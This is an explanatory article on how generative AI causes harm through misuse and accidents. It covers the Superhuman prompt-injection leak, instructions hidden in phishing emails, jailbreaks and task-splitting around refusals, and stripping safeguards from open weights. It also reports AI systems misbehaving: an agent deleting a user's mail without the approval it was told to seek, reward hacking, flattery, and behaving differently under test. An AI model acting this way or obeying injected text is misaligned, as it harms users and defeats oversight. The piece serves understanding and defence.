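# How generative AI becomes a security threat: misuse and unintended harm

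## Two ways generative AI can cause harm its makers did not intend

Generative AI is software trained on large amounts of data to produce text, code, images, sound or actions on request. It came into wide use after the American company OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Almost a billion people use such systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 100 experts contributed to it.

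Generative AI systems can cause harm that their makers never wanted in two main ways. Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to cause harm, against its developer's intention, as when a fraudster clones the voice of a victim's relative to ask for money. An unintended outcome is harm that neither the developer nor the user wanted, as when a chatbot invents a court precedent and a lawyer cites it in a brief. To prevent misuse, a developer has to recognise and stop hostile users, but preventing unintended outcomes means getting the system to do what well-meaning users actually asked for, which can be harder than it sounds.

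### How developers build and release a model

A generative AI model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. The strength of each connection between units is set by an adjustable number called a weight, and a large model has billions or trillions of weights. Developers train the model on examples instead of writing rules for how it should answer. Whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next output is a little closer to the correct one.

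Developers collect the examples mostly from the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material. During pre-training, a text model then learns to predict the next "token" (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous number of passages. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a broad range of information, but it has learned only to predict, and a good prediction isn't necessarily a helpful or safe answer.

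A second stage, post-training, turns the base model into something like an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers. People also rate its answers, and training adjusts the weights to favor the kind they prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers also reward the model for refusing requests that would help someone do harm. For mathematics and code, they can reward answers that pass an automatic check.

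This way of training models has two weaknesses. First, refusal is a learned tendency, and people can sometimes get around it by rewording a request. Second, a rater's approval is an imperfect measure of how good an answer is. Bengio and colleagues note that training too hard for approval can produce models that flatter or mislead.

The finished model can reach the public in several forms. A chatbot lets people use it through a chat window, usually with filters that block some requests and answers. A programming interface lets other companies send requests to the model from their own products. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, so it can carry out many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. Some developers also publish the model's weights for download. Anyone can then run or alter this "open-weight" model outside the developer's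 control, and the developer cannot recall it. With a chatbot or a programming interface, the company can at least watch for abuse, close accounts and change its filters.

### One email assistant, three kinds of harm

Whether a harm counts as misuse depends on who intended it. An assistant that can read and send email, for example, can be involved both in misuse and in harm that isn't misuse.

First, a criminal could use generative AI to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing by the US Government Accountability Office, warns that AI systems working together could write and deliver such emails on their own. It also cites an academic study which reported that generative AI could cut the cost of phishing by more than 95 percent. That figure doesn't show whether the emails would be more convincing or how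 many more people they would fool.

Generative AI can also cause harm when nobody intends any. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend), connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to ask before acting. It began deleting her mail without asking. Goldman (2026) reported that the setup had worked for weeks in a test inbox, and that Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

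Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports Yue's explanation that the real inbox was perhaps too large. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the agent's software compresses the earlier text so that the work can continue, and Yue believes the instruction to ask first was lost in the compression. Beforehand, she had deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find.

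Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the whole inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, puts the loss at hundreds of emails and classes the event as a malfunction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. The story comes from Yue's own posts, so the exact number matters less than the mechanism, which weeks of trials in the test inbox had not revealed.

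The third case is a mixture, in which an outsider, neither the developer nor the user, turns the assistant against its owner. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how this could happen with the AI assistant in Superhuman, an email program. The user asked only for a summary of recent mail, but the assistant followed instructions in one of the messages and sent the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to a form the attacker controlled. Superhuman has since fixed the flaw.

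The attacker intended that harm, so it looks like misuse, but the attacker needed no Superhuman account and made no request that the company could have refused. To the owner, it looks like a malfunction, because a harmless request caused a leak.

Criminals have started trying this on ordinary email users. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* covers research that the security company Barracuda published on October 7, 2026. Barracuda found phishing emails that combined a conventional lure for the person with hidden instructions that could make the person's AI assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. In another example, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false "priority action" to its summary, a change to a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, so this is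 evidence that attackers use the method, but it doesn't show how often the method works.

### Why prompt injection is hard to cure

These emails use prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. It is the most common form of the mixed case. The name dates from 2022. The weakness arises because developers join their own instructions and outside material, such as a web page or an email, into a single text (the prompt) that they give to the model.

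*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrates this with a recruiter's system. The developer instructs the system to score whether a CV meets the requirements of the job, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it. A human reader would see the developer's text as an order and the candidate's line as part of a document, but the model processes both as text from which to predict the next token.

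The title refers to an old attack on websites, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent it by passing commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation inside it. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training models to give priority to the real instructions, or by marking which text comes from outside, but David C argues that these measures may never stop attacks completely.

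If so, it makes more sense to limit the damage than to wait for a cure. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an attacker can get it to use powers the attacker lacks on the attacker's behalf. The article passes on a rule for designers that a model processing material from some party should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then also search the rest of the inbox and send things out. The rule would probably have prevented the Superhuman leak, but it would also rule out a fair amount of what people want an email assistant for, which is presumably why not all products follow it.

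### Why developers cannot foresee everything a model can do

The makers of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) can't test it against a list of what it is for, as the makers of a bridge or a pump can, because its abilities come out of training instead of being added one at a time. Developers sometimes notice these abilities late. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Still, the example shows that what a model can do depends partly on how someone asks, so the many people who use it after release may find abilities its developers missed.

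A model's abilities also depend on the software people attach to it. Outside groups have reportedly added software to some models and drawn out more hacking ability than the developers measured in tests before release. So passing a test is good evidence that a model has an ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it doesn't. Some models can now also tell when they are being tested, and may behave differently than they would in real use.

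Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output, even when they look inside the model, because the relevant information is spread across so many weights.

Tests can miss unintended outcomes just as they miss dangerous abilities. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have missed the problem.

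Even if a developer had a complete list of a model's abilities, the list would not divide neatly into safe and dangerous ones. Finding flaws in software is a clear example. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. A defender can repair such a flaw, but an attacker can use it to break in. Both may send the model an identical request, so a filter that reads the request has little basis for telling them apart. Blocking all such requests would deprive security staff of a useful tool, while allowing them all would help attackers.

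It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from this. Attackers can use any tool that works, but defenders in sectors such as energy need assurance that a tool is reliable before they use it on important systems. There is no standard way to provide that assurance yet. However, defenders can search their own software first, and some developers now restrict certain products to organisations they have vetted.

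### Measuring what AI adds

An AI system that gives a criminal useful information does not necessarily make the criminal more dangerous, because the same information may be on the first page of a web search. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available. Uplift studies measure this by giving the same task to people with and without AI. The group without AI normally has internet access, because otherwise the measured uplift would include any help that a search engine could have supplied.

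People's impressions of how much AI helps them are a poor substitute for this. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which software developers believed AI was making them more productive, but it slowed the experienced programmers down by 19 percent on complex coding tasks. An attacker or a worried official could be just as wrong about how much a chatbot is helping.

Uplift studies of dangerous work have several limitations. Researchers cannot lawfully ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they often use harmless tasks that need similar skills. The volunteers may not resemble real attackers, and the results go out of date as models improve. The results also depend on the baseline. "Marginal risk" usually means the risk a new model adds beyond existing technologies, including earlier AI models. Each release may then add only a little to the one before, even if the series as a whole has added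 a lot. A comparison with what people could do before they had any of these models measures that total increase, so it helps to know which baseline a study uses.

The fair comparison for unintended outcomes is with the person or ordinary software that would otherwise have done the job. Human professionals also make mistakes, but Bengio and colleagues think AI failures deserve separate attention, partly because they can occur on a very large scale and are hard to predict, and because users tend to trust answers that sound confident.

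### The risk groups in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use covers crime using AI-made content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable behaviour and "loss of control", the so far hypothetical case in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from wide adoption and include job losses and a weakening of people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

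Misuse and unintended outcomes correspond roughly to malicious use and malfunctions, though the authors state that their groups can overlap. Prompt injection is a mixed case, and they discuss it under both cyberattacks and reliability. Systemic risks mostly fall outside the subject. For example, a company might buy an AI system that works as promised and then employ fewer people. This harms those who lose work, but nobody has misused the system and it has not malfunctioned.

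## Warnings before wide use, 2016 to 2022

Researchers had described both misuse and unintended harm years before most people used a chatbot. Six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a paper on unintended harm in 2016, and 26 authors published one on misuse in 2018. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worked on both papers, on OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019, and on a 2022 study of abilities that appear without warning. So the early warnings came from a fairly small group, several of whom were building the systems they warned about.

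### The 2016 paper on accidents

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used the word "accident" for cases where a designer had some task in mind, perhaps only loosely specified, and the system did something harmful and unexpected instead. Public discussion of such accidents mostly concerned superintelligent machines. The authors thought this invited vague speculation, and that the ordinary machine learning of the day already had problems worth studying. They explained five of them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

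- Negative side effects. If the robot's reward depends only on cleaning fast, it may knock over a vase that stands in its way, because nothing in the reward mentions vases.
- Reward hacking, which means getting a high score by satisfying the measure of success rather than the purpose behind it. A robot that earns its reward by seeing no mess could disable its own camera.
- Scalable oversight. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to check its judgement on every object.
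- Safe exploration. A robot that learns by trial and error should experiment with mopping strategies, but putting a wet mop into an electrical socket is an experiment it should never run.
- Distributional shift, a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. Habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking arise because the designer wrote down the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem even when the designer can recognise good behaviour, because checking takes a lot of resources. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can occur even with a correct objective, if the system learns from too little or badly chosen data.

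Amodei and colleagues argued that the design mistakes behind reward hacking have general causes, so picking a better reward may not be enough. One cause is Goodhart's law, the idea from economics that a measure which tracks success under ordinary conditions stops tracking it once someone optimises for the measure. A cleaning robot's use of bleach may be a decent sign of how much it cleans, but if bleach use determines the reward, the robot can earn it by pouring bleach down the drain. Simple repairs tend to have flaws too. A penalty for any change to the surroundings would give the robot a reason to stop other people from changing things. A cap on the total reward wouldn't stop a robot from shutting its eyes to avoid seeing a mess.

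The real cases available in 2016 were mostly curiosities. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit had instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. Game-playing programs had found glitches that let them win. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" expected the problems to grow with three trends: more use of reinforcement learning (training by reward), more complex agents and environments, and more autonomy. It said that systems which only make recommendations to people usually have limited potential for harm. That looks too relaxed now, since a chatbot that only answers questions can get a lawyer into trouble by inventing a precedent.

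The list has held up better. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems to real-world uses of AI. Summer Yue's deleted emails look like another example. If the size of her real inbox led to the deletions, as she believes, the problem was distributional shift.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) dealt with people who use AI to harm others on purpose, and left out accidents. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It covered technology that had at least been demonstrated or that seemed plausible within five years.

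"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report, predicted three changes if defences did not improve. Existing threats would expand, because AI would make attacks cheaper and let more people carry them out against more targets. New threats would appear, with some attackers using AI to do what people can't do unaided, such as imitating a stranger's voice, and others exploiting weaknesses in the AI systems that defenders use. Attacks would also typically become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

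Their example of spear phishing shows the reasoning. Ordinary phishing sends the same message to huge numbers of people and makes money despite a tiny success rate. Spear phishing works better because it uses details about the victim's life and contacts, but someone has to do the research and write each message. Attackers therefore have to choose between scale and quality. A program that did the research and the writing would weaken that trade-off, and the attacker might not need to speak the victim's language.

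*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered threats in three domains. In digital security, it anticipated automated hacking and impersonation by synthetic speech. In physical security, it warned of drones and of attacks that make self-driving cars crash, for instance by altering a stop sign so that the car's software misreads it, though a person would hardly notice the change. In political security, it warned of surveillance, targeted propaganda and fabricated video of leaders. It described these political uses as most worrying in authoritarian states, but also as a possible threat to public debate in democracies.

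This forecast rested more on argument than on cases. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They cited demonstrations by well-intentioned researchers, such as a system from the security company ZeroFox that wrote tweets to suit each target's interests and got a high rate of clicks. They also cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62 percent of respondents expected attacks using AI within 12 months. However, the system that won a 2016 hacking contest between machines did poorly against human experts.

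*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) pointed out that the lack of known AI-enabled attacks proved little, since an email written by a machine can look just like one written by a person. This is a fair point, but it also makes the prediction of such attacks hard to refute. Some of the report's warnings were more specific, such as the one about weaknesses in defenders' own AI systems, which fits prompt injection well even though that term didn't appear until four years later.

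Brundage and colleagues also wanted researchers to reconsider how openly they publish. They suggested assessing the risks of some work before publication, and letting people use a system through a central service instead of releasing the system itself. Within a year, OpenAI had a model it could try a similar approach on.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 14, 2019) presented GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, though on familiar topics only about half its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

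OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2 and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam or phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure the decision was right. It knew that others could reproduce the work, so it aimed to gain time for discussion.

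According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted its "staged release" policy only in May, some months after the first announcement. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full version with 1.5 billion in November.

Meanwhile, the company looked for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who understood little of the technology. They attributed this talk to press coverage, and it had declined by mid-May. They saw no one writing code to use the model for spam or phishing. However, they could not observe the groups they thought most likely to have the means and motive for misuse,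 such as state-backed hackers. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

Outside partners tested how GPT-2 could be misused. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people real and generated news articles. OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would. Many readers who noticed errors explained them away. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and used it to generate propaganda for four ideologies.

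OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but considered this too low for the detector to be used on its own. In August the company had suggested that a working system might need at least 99.9 percent accuracy. The bar is so high because there is so much genuine text. A detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million posts written by people.

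By then, withholding the model was becoming less effective. More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided not to publish a copy, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could. Readers also rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's (6.91 versus 6.72 out of 10), which OpenAI gave as one reason for releasing the full model.

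Critics had objected from the start, for different reasons. IEEE Spectrum recounts complaints that OpenAI had exaggerated the model's power in order to create hype, and had broken laboratories' norm of sharing data, code and trained models. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton found the technology unremarkable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to how the company had gone about it, particularly to its hinting at dangers without backing them up. The magazine The Gradient published essays on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called for the model to be made public, while *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could only progress sustainably if researchers considered misuse before release.

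The public didn't have the full GPT-2 model for most of the nine months that passed without visible misuse, so that record, though it seems to favor the critics, can't show what an immediate release would have done. Solaiman and colleagues also noted that getting consistently convincing messages out of GPT-2 still took considerable human supervision. They expected the risk to rise once someone built an interface that unskilled people could easily use, though they couldn't say when. The lack of visible misuse in 2019 may have had more to do with GPT-2 being hard to use than with too few people being willing to abuse a better tool.

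Staged release also depends on keeping material secret until its planned release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered it as a hosted service in 2022.

### A drug-design program in reverse

In 2022, scientists published a demonstration of possible harm that was harder to dismiss than the concerns about GPT-2, although it involved a very different sort of generative model. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how it came about. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, looks for new medicines with a program called MegaSyn, which proposes molecules and scores them on their predicted effects. The company normally uses toxicity data to avoid dangerous side effects. After an invitation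 to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons, its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and the scientist Fabio Urbina used the program to look for toxic molecules instead.

The program proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included known chemical weapons as well as new molecules, many of which the program scored as more toxic than an existing nerve agent. Urbina was struck by how closely the process resembled the company's normal work. He and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, and stopped without narrowing the list or testing any of the molecules.

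The experiment produced only a list of designs and predictions. Nobody made the new molecules or checked whether anyone could. The known weapons on the list suggest that the program was searching among the right kinds of molecules, but an attacker could have learned about those weapons elsewhere. The experiment also did not compare the program's output with what a trained chemist could do without it, so it did not measure uplift.

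Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, objected that in past programmes, what looked possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied, in effect, that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the work. Both claims can be true. Faster design helps an attacker little if making and handling the substance is the hard part, and a list of 40,000 candidates doesn't show whether it is. Weapons studies from 2023 on tried to test such questions more directly.

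Urbina, Ekins and their co-authors proposed vetting users before giving them access to models or data that are easy to misuse, and offering such programs through an interface that limits what a user can generate. These controls would do little to stop an attacker who already owns the software, as the company did here. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation would be premature until someone showed that the technology helps to make weapons.

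### Do new abilities appear without warning?

Urbina and Ekins knew what they were asking their program to do, but the developer of a general-purpose language model may not know which dangerous tasks to test. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that this problem gets worse because such models are predictable in one respect and unpredictable in another.

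A model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly and predictably as developers increase the model's size, training data and computing power. The relation is close to a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. A company can therefore estimate how much a larger model will improve overall performance before paying for it, which makes the investment less risky.

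Particular abilities can improve abruptly as models grow, which makes them harder to predict than average performance. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1 percent of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8 percent of the time, and the one with 175 billion 80 percent. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing gives 25 percent, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 percent, while the full model with 280 billion scored 60 percent. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than as an average over a season. They warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way, after being absent from every smaller model tested.

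In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They said nobody could predict such an ability just by extending the trend from the smaller models.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a less mysterious explanation. Many tests give credit only for a perfect answer. If an answer takes $L$ steps and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of a perfect answer is $p^L$. This number can stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply, even though $p$ rises steadily. For a task of ten steps:

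| Chance that each step succeeds | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

When a model's accuracy on each step of a ten-step task rises from 80 to 95 percent, the average number of correct steps rises from 8 to 9.5, which looks like modest progress. The chance of getting all ten steps right rises from about 11 percent to about 60 percent. Someone who saw only the change in perfect runs might conclude that the model had suddenly acquired a new ability.

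The formula assumes that a mistake at one step has no bearing on the next, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue for language models. It still matched what they found. They had GPT-3 models of several sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Scored on perfect answers, the longer problems showed a sharp jump. Scored on how many corrections each answer needed, the same answers showed steady improvement. Larger test sets also revealed that the small models were not at zero. (A model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent will usually get nothing right on a test of 100 questions.)

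They then looked at published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92 percent of the claimed cases used one of two all-or-nothing measures, either an exact match with the right answer or a multiple-choice mark of one or zero. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models, where nobody had reported them, by choosing a strict enough measure.

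Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models can never gain an ability abruptly, and later work suggests that some do. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a tipping point on two multiple-choice tests that remained when the researchers scored models by the probability they assigned to the right answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in the random numbers used in training. On an addition task, their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, so whether a given model learned the task was partly luck. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. It is still unclear which jumps reflect a real change in how the model works.

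So Schaeffer's group seems right that many reported jumps came from the scoring, and that developers could have predicted them with a finer measure. Such a measure is useful for safety because it lets developers track partial success at a dangerous task instead of waiting for the first complete one. But an attacker usually needs the whole task to work, so the steep column in the table is the one that matters for judging the danger. An attacker who can tell success from failure can also try again. At 11 percent per attempt, 20 independent attempts give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success.

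The choice of measure also makes no difference for abilities that nobody thought to test. In a deliberately objectionable example, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, a use they oppose. The largest model was right 63 percent of the time, close to the 66 percent of COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm. When the prompt mentioned race, the rate at which the model wrongly predicted reoffending was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Accuracy had risen with model size, but a developer would have discovered the ability or the bias only by testing for it.

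## Public release and the limits of built-in refusals, from 2022

In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues expected misuse to become more likely once someone built an interface that unskilled people could use. That happened in 2022. In August, Stability AI published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion, which could run on a good home computer. In September, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its image generator DALL-E 2, and on November 30 it released ChatGPT free on the web. Programmers had been able to rent similar language models from OpenAI for some time, so the ability wasn't very new. But now anyone who could type a question could use it, and post-training had made the answers much more useful.

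ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release. OpenAI has since reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million that October, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The latest figure is more than 1.2 billion, of whom over 100 million pay, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That figure excludes people who use only a rival's chatbot or run a model themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents called dots, which run continuously, act without being prompted and can sign in to websites with the user's permission.

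With so many users, even very rare misuse adds up. Nobody knows the real rate, but if, for example, one weekly user in 100,000 wanted help with something seriously harmful, that would be 12,000 people a week. No staff could read every conversation to find them, so developers rely heavily on the model to refuse such requests.

### How a model learns to refuse

A developer starts with a policy on what the model should refuse, such as requests for instructions for making weapons. Staff and contractors, often with help from other models, write many requests that break the policy and pair them with refusals. They also write requests that only sound alarming and pair those with useful answers, so that the model doesn't refuse every request that mentions poison. Training on these pairs makes a refusal the likely continuation of a forbidden request. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then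 strengthens the model's tendency to refuse forbidden requests and answer harmless ones. Testers called red-teamers try to get harmful answers out of the model, and the developer adds the attempts that work to the next round of training examples.

Refusal training only makes some answers more likely than others. It doesn't give the model the kind of fixed rule that lets an ordinary program check dates of birth and turn away everyone under 18. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave on a new input, even one very similar to its training examples. The same model may also answer the same question differently on two occasions.

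In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two reasons why refusals fail. One is that refusal training covers a far narrower range of text than the training that gives a model its abilities. The model can therefore understand and carry out kinds of requests that nobody thought to include in the refusal training. Red-teaming fills only the gaps that red-teamers find, so other people may still discover more after it ends.

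The other reason is that developers train the same weights to follow instructions, to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and a request can be worded so that these goals conflict. Training harder for refusal can also block legitimate questions, such as a nurse asking which dose of a drug is lethal. Rescorla notes that models already refuse some innocent requests, which gives innocent users a reason to try again. A developer therefore can't treat everyone who rephrases a refused question as an attacker.

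Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested their explanation on OpenAI's GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude. At least one of their attacks worked for every request in a set drawn from the companies' own red-teaming. They doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem, because a more capable model also understands more kinds of request that its refusal training did not cover. These models date from 2023, and developers have since added other protections around their models, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that flag or block dangerous requests and answers.

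GAO concluded in December 2025 that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards. It mentioned researchers who said they had bypassed a new system's safeguards one day after its release and obtained instructions for an incendiary weapon. GAO didn't report whether the instructions would have worked or whether a web search would have found the same information.

A safeguard can be useful even if some people get around it. Its practical value depends on how many people it stops and how much work it causes the others. Rescorla rates the safeguards of models that run on the developer's computers as "modestly effective", and doesn't think it practical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. Refusals are still useful because many of the people who gained access in 2022 had no special skill, and a plain refusal may be enough to stop someone who was only half serious.

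### Harmful work in harmless-looking pieces

A better-trained model might still help with a harmful project if a user shows it only one part. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian operator who used free Claude accounts to develop spyware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. The operator disguised some of the pages as tools for getting around censorship. One spyware component recorded what people typed while using the messaging app Telegram.

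Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious direct requests. But the operator also divided projects into pieces that each looked like ordinary web development and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic admits that its safeguards were less consistent against the divided work but gives no refusal rate for it, so the size of the difference is unknown. Even refusing nine out of ten requests is weaker protection than it sounds when accounts are free and a refused user loses only a little time.

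Anthropic reports a similar pattern in the accounts of two linked units that it associates with Iran's security agencies. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with many of those for surveillance software. This isn't very surprising, since code that collects user names from a social network looks much the same whether it is for a marketing firm or a security agency.

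As with the search for software flaws, the purpose isn't clear from the request alone, and training on more examples of harmful requests can't change that. The developer has to look for patterns across sessions and accounts, and Anthropic eventually found and banned both groups. Anthropic described only operations that it noticed, and it picked them for being notable or new, so they can't show how often divided work gets through.

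### What changes when the weights are public

A developer can look across accounts only if the model runs on computers the developer controls. Publishing the weights permanently removes this ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that the developer can't strengthen the safeguards on copies people have already downloaded.

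A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, because that training is part of the weights. But AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily, and safeguards barely hindered AISI's own tests of recent open models. Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that further training can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally, even when the data is harmless. A company that adapts an open model for customer service, for example, may end up with a less cautious model than it downloaded, and may not notice unless it tests for this.

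Even the developer of a closed model can lose control over what people make with it. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a mass surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform ran on other models installed locally, so the ban did not affect the finished system.

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights has to do its safety work beforehand. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a far weaker model, for nine months. Two weeks may be enough to find some faults, but any found after release will already be in every copy.

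### The case for openness

Open weights have substantial benefits, and AISI, which worries about their misuse, acknowledges many of them. A hospital or a bank can run an open model without sending its data to the model's developer. A business can build on it knowing that nobody will alter or discontinue the version it uses. Some safety research requires access to the weights, including part of AISI's own. Open models can also be much cheaper. A long simulated cyberattack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with two closed models from Anthropic, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. (Low prices help attackers too.)

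Another argument for open models is that if only a few companies offer capable models, those companies decide what everyone else may do with them, and customers have to trust the companies to handle their data and provide honest answers. Rescorla considers it critical that trusted developers offer open models as well as hosted ones, because people who want an open model will otherwise get one from a less trustworthy developer.

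Defenders use open models as well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the view of Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. Both have a point, since Hugging Face has many people who know how to use a model in an emergency and most hospitals lack such staff.

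The most careful treatment of the dispute is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. They argued that the harm people could do with an open model is the wrong thing to measure. What counts is the marginal risk, with closed models and older technology as the baseline. To estimate it, they proposed working through six steps:

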